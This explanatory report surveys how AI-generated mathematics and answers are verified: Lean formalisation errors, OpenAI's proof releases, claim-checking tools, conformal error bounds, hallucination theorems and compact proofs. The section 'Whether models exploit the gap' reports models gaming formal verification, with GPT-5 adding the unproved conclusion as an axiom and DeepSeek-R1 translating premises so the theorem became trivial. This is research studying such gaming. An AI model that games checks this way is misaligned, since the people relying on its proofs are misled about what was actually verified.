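Suppose someone wants to prove that no tenant is behind on the rent. They record the amounts paid and owed as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and write the claim as "paid − owed ≥ 0". Lean's subtraction on natural numbers has to return a natural number, so 3 − 5 is 0. The claim is therefore true for every tenant, including one who has paid only 3 of the 5 owed, and Lean accepts a proof of it. If the amounts were integers, 3 − 5 would be −2 and the claim would be false for that tenant.

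A theorem can also be *vacuous*, meaning that nothing satisfies its conditions. "Every lease signed before 2000 and after 2010 has a 60-day notice period" is true because no such lease exists. The same sentence with 30 days is also true, and Lean would accept proofs of both.

Conflicting conditions can be much harder to see in research mathematics. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a project to formalise the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, the complex numbers x + iy at which this function equals zero. The handbook lists the zeros with positive x and y by distance from the origin, but the Lean version listed them by increasing x.

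No such list exists. The zeros far from the origin have y close to 0, and for every zero x + iy, y + ix is also a zero. Some zeros therefore have x arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero has the smallest x, and the list has no first entry. The theorem assumed that such a list exists, and any conclusion follows from a false assumption. Lean accepted the proof, and every language model that compared the statement with the handbook accepted the translation.

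Careful people also make mistakes when translating theorems into formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal. The researchers wrote the statements in Lean by hand and reviewed them, then ran several AI audits. They found their own mistakes in 11 of the 50. For another seven, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. By October 2026, contributors to FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections to translations.

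By that month, the best automated system had proved 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements in Lean. As proofs become easier to produce, checking the statements becomes a larger share of the remaining work.

### Programs that meet the wrong specification

Proof assistants and related tools can also verify software. A programmer writes a specification of what the program must do, and the tool proves that the program does it for every possible input, whereas tests can only cover some inputs. The earlier-described proofs about the assistant language LLMbda are of this kind.

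A specification can omit something its author wanted. Amster and Baker give the example of a program that has to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Another specification was meant for a program that removes the first item from a list, but it required the result to be the list without its last item. A program that removes the last item instead of the first therefore passes verification.

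Amster and Baker cite a benchmark for verified programs whose designers reread their own specifications and judged about a tenth too weak and a further sixth poorly translated from the original task. One way to catch a weak specification is to search for a trivial program that meets it, such as one that returns an empty list. If such a program exists, the specification is too weak, but failing to find one doesn't show that the specification is complete.

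### Whether models exploit the gap

When one model writes both the formal statement and the proof, it could make the statement easier to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems, each with a few premises in English and a conclusion. The model had to write the premises as axioms in Lean and prove the conclusion true or false, or report that neither was possible. The researchers ran every problem three times under each of four conditions.

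- In the *baseline* condition, the model chose its own answer.
- In the *directed* condition, it had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem ran once with "true" and once with "false", so at least one of the two attempts should have failed.
- The *nudged* condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and removed the example of a model reporting failure.
- In the *two-stage* condition, one call wrote the axioms and the statement, and a second call had to prove the statement from them.

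In the baseline condition, about 95% to 99% of outputs compiled, and 94% to 98% of the "true" and "false" answers were right. When the models couldn't prove the answer they had been told to prove, they usually reported failure. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, reviewed 124 wrong answers from the first three conditions and classified 95 of the translations as faithful. This is puzzling because a valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer. Some of these problems probably had wrong labels, contradictory premises or ambiguous wording, and the judge may have missed some mistranslations. The hint seems to have had an effect, since the judge found unfaithful translations in 17 of 49 wrong answers with it and 12 of 75 without it.

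Separating the two jobs made the results worse. In the two-stage condition, GPT-5 added axioms during the proof in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This mostly happened after an earlier proof attempt had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it made mistakes when it first wrote them.

In one problem, a premise gave the location of someone's win and the conclusion named the event, so the proof needed an extra rule connecting the location to the event. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't finish the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then reported the answer as uncertain rather than proved. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it named the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem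 trivial".

A program can detect GPT-5's change by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. In ordinary mathematics, the axiom audit would also catch it, because a new theorem shouldn't need new axioms. Comparing axioms doesn't reveal DeepSeek-R1's mistake, which can be found only by reading the English premise beside the formal one. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated a design "by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge missed the error, so Kim and colleagues can't rule out that the models mistranslated more often than the study found.

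### Translating the statement back

Amster and Baker's claimcheck uses one model to translate a formal statement into English and a second to judge whether the translation matches the original requirement. The first model never sees the requirement, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to find sorting in the specification even when it isn't there.

The tool's test set has 3,234 pairs, each matching a requirement with a formal statement in Lean, in the proof assistants Isabelle or Rocq, or in Dafny, a language for verified programs. In 1,380 pairs, someone deliberately changed the meaning of one side, for example by negating a theorem or changing a number. In another 1,029, the formal statement had a new form but the same meaning, so a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits. All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs still passed Dafny's verifier.

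The table averages the share of faithful pairs that a method accepted and the share of faulty pairs that it caught. The second row gives the score for a single call to the same judge with a list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of error. Claimcheck's judge also had this list.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both sides | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
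| The same, with the list | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the faithful pairs. Of the 665 faulty Lean statements, claimcheck caught 88.4% and missed about 77, while the single call with the list caught 95.9% and missed about 27. Someone deciding whether to rely on a proof may prefer the single call because it misses fewer faulty statements, even though it raises more false alarms.

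The tool caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty pairs when the researchers showed the first model the requirement, so hiding it did help. The list and the back-translation mattered less with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4% to 94.8% in a single call without the list, and adding a back-translation made almost no difference when it had the list.

The test is easy in some respects. Most of the faulty Isabelle and Rocq statements simply negated the correct one, and every item in the set was short. A research paper, by contrast, can depend on dozens of definitions, any of which may be wrong.

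### Adding checks that don't depend on a model's judgement

In the handbook project, Mei and Douglas combine comparisons by language models with two mechanical checks.

In the *semantic check*, one model compares the Lean statement directly with the handbook, and two others translate it back and compare the result. The statement must be judged faithful in both comparisons.

The *numerical check* converts the statement into a calculation, picks points from its domain and computes both sides to high precision. If a translation has the wrong sign, the two sides won't match.

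The *vacuity check* replaces the conclusion of a finished proof with a meaningless placeholder and reruns Lean on the proof. A normal proof then fails. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion, probably because the theorem's conditions contradict each other. The researchers found the problem with the theorem about the Fresnel zeros this way.

They tested the combination on 471 statements from the handbook project and two outside collections of university mathematics. For each method, the table shows how many of the accepted statements were labelled wrong.

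| Method | Handbook | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 14 of 153 (9.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 10 of 227 (4.4%) | 26 of 176 (14.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 72 of 232 (31.0%) | 24 of 261 (9.2%) | 44 of 206 (21.4%) |

The combined method also flagged 45.1% of the correct handbook statements, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, so people or other programs would have many more false alarms to review. The handbook rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because 61% of the test statements were wrong, some by design.

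The numerical check was especially precise on the Beyond Compilation set. It flagged 41 statements labelled correct in the set, and expert review found a real defect in all 41. Many of those defects were in the original English. One problem claimed that a single constant C bounds the error of an approximation for every number of terms. For eᶻ with m = 1, this requires |z| ≤ C|z|² for every z with |z| ≤ 1. Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which no constant satisfies as z approaches 0. The Lean version faithfully translated this false claim, and none of the language models flagged it.

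The numerical check works only where a computer can evaluate both sides, which excludes many limits and infinite sums. It can also fail to detect when a Lean statement covers a narrower range of inputs than the handbook's.

By the time of the paper, the project had translated 1,326 of the handbook's 8,833 numbered equations into Lean. It had complete proofs for 1,142 but had verified only 641 of the translations. At least 501 equations therefore had a complete proof of an unverified translation.

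### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from one of its models, all with Lean proofs. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped to formalise the proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", and took this to mean that Lean had verified every step. An auditor would also want to see which axioms the proofs use and to compare each formal statement with the problem it is meant to represent.

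In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), an internal model produced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds that the result concerns a fluid acted on by a smooth external force. The model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

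The Lean code and the paper contained different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how this can happen with a simple example. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof based on the right factors. Lean therefore accepted the theorem even though the original argument was wrong.

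In OpenAI's paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the Lean version differs from the paper's in both the bound and the method of proof. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Lean therefore guarantees the final theorem but not the written lemmas. A mathematician who reuses the lemma with m + 4 derivatives relies on an argument that the Lean code doesn't cover.

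OpenAI replied that its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. That is plausible, but the company had described the Lean files as formalisations of the results presented in the paper, and a reader could easily assume that they also formalised the paper's argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. People can still check a particular translation.

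### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The claimed results include solutions to several famous open problems.

*An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of OpenAI's main results have a Lean proof. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, that the company had published about half the results without full verification. The two figures don't quite match, perhaps because they count different things.

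The accounts by Free Press Journal and Techno-Science don't name anyone who compared the Lean statements with the manuscripts. OpenAI consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to publish the results. The panel hasn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

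OpenAI says some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company describes the manuscripts as raw research data. OpenAI has promised quick corrections and keeps earlier versions public.

A day later, OpenAI made its first withdrawals, removing three manuscripts and leaving 719. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Lean's kernel catches mistakes like a sign error in a proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI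 a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He is most concerned about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

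Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof can establish that such a result is true before anyone understands why, but only if someone can read its formal statement. Without a Lean proof, a referee has to follow the whole argument. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 groups of results from the release and extracts their new ideas, but doesn't certify the proofs.

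AI checkers may help with the rest. *OSVerify*, a system that reviews written proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision. These papers address famous problems, so they are too unusual a sample to estimate the error rate of the October release.

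Such reviews offer much weaker assurance than Lean's kernel. The same notes describe another mathematician's manuscript in which GPT-6 Pro had repaired an error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex found nothing wrong, but *OSVerify* then found another error that broke the proof.

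## Statistical and proved bounds on error rates

Most language-model answers don't correspond to a theorem. A short biography of a journalist, for example, has no formal statement for Lean to check. A guarantee for such answers can instead put an upper bound on how often they are wrong.

The best-known method is *conformal factuality*, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. It deletes the doubtful parts of each answer and uses a sample of human-checked answers to decide how much to delete.

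### From checked answers to a threshold

The method has six steps.

1. A model answers n sample questions and splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A program scores every claim, with higher scores for claims that seem more likely to be true. In *frequency scoring*, the model answers the same question five more times, and the score is the number of those answers that contain the claim.
3. People label every claim in the sample answers as true or false.
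4. For each sample answer i, the program finds the lowest threshold rᵢ that leaves only true claims.
5. The program sorts these n thresholds and picks the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the error rate the operator will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.
6. When a new question arrives, the model answers it, and the program deletes every claim that doesn't score above the chosen threshold. A model then merges the remaining claims into ordinary prose.

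The threshold rᵢ is the score of the highest-scoring false claim in answer i. Suppose an answer contains five claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the claim that scored 0.7 is false. The threshold is then 0.7, and deleting every claim that scored 0.7 or lower removes the false claim and two true ones. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible threshold because no claim needs to be deleted.

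With 99 sample answers and an error rate of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the program uses the 90th smallest threshold. The nine sample answers with higher thresholds would each still contain a false claim.

The new answer also has a threshold, although nobody knows it. The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the 99 sample cases and the new one could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent random draws from the same source meet this condition. The new answer's threshold is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the thresholds. It has one of the 90 lowest ranks with probability 90/100, and in that case the chosen threshold is high enough to remove all its false claims. In general,

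P(every claim left in the new answer is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The probability also can't exceed 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 91% in this example, so the method doesn't overshoot its target by much. Both results require that no two thresholds are equal, so Mohri and Hashimoto add a tiny amount of random noise to break ties. The sample also has to be large enough for the desired error rate. With 99 thresholds, an error rate of 0.1% would require the 100th smallest, which doesn't exist.

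### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee is an average over answers, so it may not hold for every kind of question. For example, if 80% of questions are about famous people and the rest are about obscure people, and 95% of the first group's answers and 70% of the second's are correct after filtering, the overall rate is 90%.

The 90% rate is also an average over possible samples. An operator normally labels one sample and keeps using the threshold it gives, which may be a little too low or too high. If the 99 answers are independent draws, the true rate for that threshold has a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. With 999 answers, the standard deviation is about one point.

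"Correct" means correct according to the people who labelled the sample. If a property manager's staff check sample answers against the original leases and never open the addenda, they will label "60 days" as true, and the guarantee will cover agreement with the original leases. Careful labelling would raise the threshold if such errors were common, but it might not remove this one. If the model overlooks the addendum in all five of its extra answers, "60 days" gets the highest possible score and could be among the 10% of answers that the guarantee allows to be wrong.

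An empty answer always counts as correct, because it contains no false claims. The proof depends on this because it requires every answer to have some threshold that makes it safe, and a threshold that deletes every claim always does. A system that replied "I don't know" to every question would therefore satisfy the guarantee for any α. The guarantee also holds if the scores are random numbers, although the program would then have to delete many true claims to reach the target.

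The promised rate counts empty answers as correct, so it can overstate how often answers with content are correct. If 40 of every 100 filtered answers are empty and 90 of the 100 count as correct, only 50 of the 60 answers with content are correct, or 83%. An operator should therefore report how often the system returns nothing, along with the error rate.

### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 around the end of 2023, using 50 questions from each of three sets. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crd-workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as true and unverifiable ones as false, so their results still depended on choices about what "correct" means.

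Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On questions people typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points, from a little over 75%. On competition mathematics, deleting about a tenth of the claims gave a similar gain. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is far behind current models.

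To test the guarantee, the researchers randomly split each set in half 1,000 times, chose a threshold on one half and measured correctness on the other. On average, correctness closely matched the target. It varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine points, which is unsurprising with only 25 answers in each half.

Filtering can help without producing a complete answer. In one example from the mathematics set, the model had to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It correctly gave i for the first and last terms, but also gave i for the middle term, which is actually −i. The filter deleted that step and left i + i⁻²⁵ + i for the reader to finish. In another example, the model originally gave a Colombian high jumper's birth date, medals and personal best. In the filtered version, it expressed uncertainty and recommended a search engine.

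In the last step of the method, a model merges the claims into prose, and the proof also assumes that this model neither adds nor removes any claims. Users could check this if they were shown the list of claims beside the prose.

### Reasoning in which each step depends on the last

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin a mathematical argument, because a step may be true but make no sense without an earlier one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must find two unknown coordinates, p and q, of points on a line. The model calculates the slope in two ways, sets the results equal and correctly gets p = 8. It then sets up the right equation for q but solves it incorrectly. The original filter removes the wrong value of q, but also the second calculation of the slope. The next step still refers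 to that calculation, so a reader can't follow the argument even though every remaining step is true.

A stricter standard, *coherent factuality*, applies to an ordered list of claims. Each claim must be deducible from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. The standard doesn't define "deducible" because what counts as deducible depends on the reader. A step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

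To apply this standard, a model draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it. The filter considers only selections that include everything their claims depend on. In the slope example, it can't keep the equation for p without the calculation that the equation uses. The program then finds the threshold from labelled examples as before, except that people judge whether the whole selection is coherent and correct.

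On mathematical problems, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% correctness by this standard while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. GPT-4o generated the graphs, and the researchers could not enforce their validity, although they report that the graphs worked well enough in practice. The standard also doesn't require relevance, so a correct, well-argued solution to a different problem would pass.

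### Different promises for different answers

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, address the problem that an average can hide weak results on some topics. In their tests, answers on subjects that were probably under-represented were substantially less likely to be correct, even after the original filtering.

They also address the problem that imperfect scores make the filter delete many true claims. Their method adapts the promised level to each answer, lowering it to keep the answer more complete. For instance, the promised level might be 90% for a famous politician's biography but only 65% for a minor official's, where reaching 90% would require deleting almost everything. Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe this guarantee as weaker but adaptive.

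An adaptive rate seems more useful to most readers than a single rate, as long as the system displays it with each answer. A tenant could then use the rates to decide which answers to act on and which to check. But the rate is still a statistical guarantee about many similar cases, and it can't establish that any particular answer is right.

### When the model or the documents change

Exchangeability can easily fail, for example when users start asking harder questions, the law changes, or the provider updates the model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a change of model by setting thresholds with the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then applying those thresholds to claims from an open-source model. Correctness could fall below the target, especially when the target was high.

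This is probably because the same score can mean different things for different models. If a weaker model more often repeats the same mistake in all five extra answers, a threshold chosen for GPT-4 will let more of its mistakes through. Some scores based on entailment models seemed to withstand the change, but filtering with them removed many true claims. A safe response is to label a new sample whenever the model changes. A secret switch to a cheaper model, which a proof of inference would expose, therefore also invalidates this guarantee.

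With retrieval, the operator must also keep the search program and document collection constant, because the labelled sample tests the whole system. If a property manager calibrates an assistant on ordinary leases and then adds several hundred with complicated addenda, the proof no longer covers the old threshold. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise concludes that a changed distribution requires recalibration, and that a failed search violates the method's assumption about the evidence.

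According to *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), researchers know less about systems in which each search depends on the previous result. An assistant might look up who owns a building and then search for that landlord's standard lease. If the first search returns the wrong landlord, the second can find a genuine clause that seems to support a false answer, and a score based on whether a passage supports the claim could then be high. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) evaluates conformal factuality in systems where an agent handles the retrieval.

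If the calibration sample included such failures at their usual rate, the guarantee would still hold on average, because the program would choose a higher threshold to compensate. The guarantee no longer holds when these failures become more common after calibration. Operators can detect this by continuing to label a small random sample of new answers, which costs money but requires no new theory.

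### Why a well-calibrated model invents facts

Filtering lowers the error rate by removing some of a model's output. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts text well must generate falsehoods at some minimum rate, even with a better architecture or cleaner data.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. No rule allows a model to work out such a fact from others. The main version of the theorem makes these assumptions:

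- The world doesn't change, and the n training documents are independent random draws.
- Each document contains at most one such fact, and everything in the documents is true.
- Plausible false statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- After training, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other.
- The model writes without a prompt.

The theorem also uses a measure of *calibration*, which is how closely a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, if a calibrated model produces each of several statements with probability one in a million, then on average each one makes up one in a million of the facts in real text.

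Suppose 1,000 training documents each describe one lunch, and 200 of the lunches appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate uses this share, 20%, as the probability that the next document will describe a lunch that isn't in the training data. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% or more of its probability to lunches that aren't in the training data. It can't distinguish the ones that happened from the far more numerous ones that didn't, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

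With probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of invented facts ≥ M − C − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, C measures how far the model is from perfect calibration, and e⁻ˢ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. With a million documents, M = 20%, C = 2%, e⁻ˢ = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 1%, the last two terms are about 0.03% and 0.6%, so the model invents facts at least 17% of the time when it writes about this topic.

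The theorem gives no reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules, or to invent publications, because most real ones appear many times in the training data. The same argument probably applies to well-known court cases, so the invented citations in legal filings need another explanation, such as the model's limited capacity. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document in its prompt, since a program that could recognise such mistakes could filter them out. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the tenant's assistant overlooked her addendum.

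### Models that can decline to answer

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the conclusion, suggested by their paper's title, that false statements are unavoidable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, which can reduce false statements but make the model less calibrated.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a system that can use a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never invents a fact, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, because real text answers many of the questions it declines. They conclude that errors are inevitable only for *base models*, which have been trained only to predict text.

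They also extend the theorem to models that receive questions and may reply "I don't know". In this version, a *singleton* is a question that the training data answers exactly once. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − C.

S is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. C again measures miscalibration, but at only one probability cut-off. For birthdays, E is 364. With a billion examples and S = 20%, a perfectly calibrated model would err at least 18.9% of the time. With a million examples, the minimum would be only about 8%, because the third term is much larger.

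This version follows from a more general result that a model must produce errors when it writes if its probabilities are poor at separating valid statements from errors. Arbitrary facts are one cause, and too little context is another. Some old models chose each word using only the previous two. After "out of", such a model can't use the "she" or "he" that began the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both beginnings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however often the two phrases appeared in its training data.

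The 2025 paper also addresses why further training hasn't solved the problem. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers reviewed gave no credit for declining to answer.

They propose stating a required confidence t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9, which is positive only if p is above 90%. The same four researchers made a similar argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in May 2026.

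The mathematics of the scoring is beyond dispute. It is harder to settle how much of the problem scoring explains, because developers can reward caution in training even if public tests don't. Better scoring would encourage a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but guaranteeing a maximum error rate would still require labelled answers or a proof about the model.

### Proofs from a model's weights

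*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracy rates for very small models without relying on a labelled sample. The researchers shortened the proofs using findings from *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

The researchers trained 151 single-layer transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

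A proof has two parts: a general argument that a program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture, and a record of running that program on a particular model's weights. The second part is much longer, so the researchers estimate a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The simplest program tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time.

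The table gives the average results for four of the 102 strategies they tried.

| Proof strategy | Proved minimum accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Consider groups of three numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Consider pairs of numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| Consider pairs, without the averaging method described below | 34.9% | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

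The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. It shows only that the model fails on at most 790,000 inputs, while the true number of failures is about 13,000.

### Why understanding shortens a proof

The models solve the task by attending to each number about 3.4 times as much as to the number that is one smaller, then copying the numbers they attend to. Given 12, 40, 41 and 7, a model attends most to 41, less than a third as much to 40, and almost not at all to 12 and 7. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

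The model's output depends on an attention-weighted average of the four numbers' contributions. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, it is also right on any mixture of them. They therefore check only inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. They assume the least favourable order for each of these inputs. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

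The shorter proofs also avoid checking every set of three numbers. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the input contains whichever of them does the most damage. This works because the model gives these numbers so little attention that even the worst one usually can't change the answer. Someone who didn't know how the model distributes its attention would have no reason to group the numbers this way.

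However, worst-case assumptions can be far too pessimistic. Suppose an output is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. The parts contribute 10 and 0 when the number is 1, and 0 and 10 when it is 2, so the total is always 10. But a proof that finds the minimum of each part separately gives a lower bound of 0, as though the number could be 1 and 2 at once. The averaging method moves the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before finding the minimums, which here gives the correct total of 10. In the table, this method doubles the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

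In general, a proof must assume the worst about any part of the model that it doesn't explain or check. A faulty explanation therefore lowers the accuracy that the proof can establish, but it can't make the proof invalid. Gross and colleagues found that the bounds tended to be tighter when their simplified account of attention was closer to what the model did.

A random test could also estimate these models' accuracy well. If a model were right on 99.9% of 10,000 random inputs, its true accuracy would almost certainly be close to that. The proof removes the small chance of a misleading sample, but like the test, it covers only a specified mix of inputs. Gross and colleagues gave every input the same weight, so someone who used the model mainly on difficult inputs could see much lower accuracy.

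### How far compact proofs have scaled

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. In these models, a product of four matrices determines most of the attention. Replacing the whole product with a simple approximation causes little error. But a proof that approximates each matrix separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst way overestimates the total error by orders of magnitude, so the accuracy it guarantees is close to zero. The real errors mostly don't combine this way, but the researchers have no short explanation of why.

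A large language model has many layers, so this problem would arise repeatedly in a proof about one. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. That could give useful estimates for larger models, but the result would not be a proof in the ordinary sense.

Later researchers have applied the method to somewhat harder tasks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), they proved meaningful bounds for a transformer that does modular addition and for models that learn more general group operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation of a model, since a good explanation should let researchers prove more with less computation.

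These tasks have exact rules for the right answer, whereas a proof about answering questions on a lease would first need a formal description of the questions people ask and the correct reply to each. People also have to write the general arguments by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper discusses deriving proofs from a *crosscoder*, a separate network trained to describe a model's internal activity in terms of features that several layers share.

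## Certificates for a whole question-answering pipeline

A proof of inference, an exact quotation and a bound on error rates each cover only one part of a system. An assistant that answers questions about a lease searches for passages, writes an answer and may then send a notice. In May 2026, Koomullil proposed issuing certificates for several such steps and combining them into one record for each answer. The single-author company preprint includes tests of individual certificates but not of the combined record.

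### The trust boundary

Koomullil draws a *trust boundary* between the language models and a set of Lean programs. The models split answers into claims, compare the claims with passages and propose actions. The Lean programs take these results as given and check what follows from them.

Each certificate contains a hash of the models' results. An auditor can check the hash, rerun Lean's kernel and list the axioms without seeing the weights or the prompt. These checks usually take less than a second. Producing the certificates takes much more work. Koomullil's rough, unmeasured estimate is that the most demanding settings could take 5 to 20 times as much work as an ordinary answer.

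Judgements that Lean can't check appear in the certificates as named axioms. There are five:

- A model's paraphrases keep the meaning of a text, and its deliberate changes alter it.
- The entailment model correctly judges whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim.
- The list of claims faithfully represents the answer.
- The confidence score for each step of a chain of reasoning is no higher than the step's real chance of being right.
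- Repeated samples from a model are independent.

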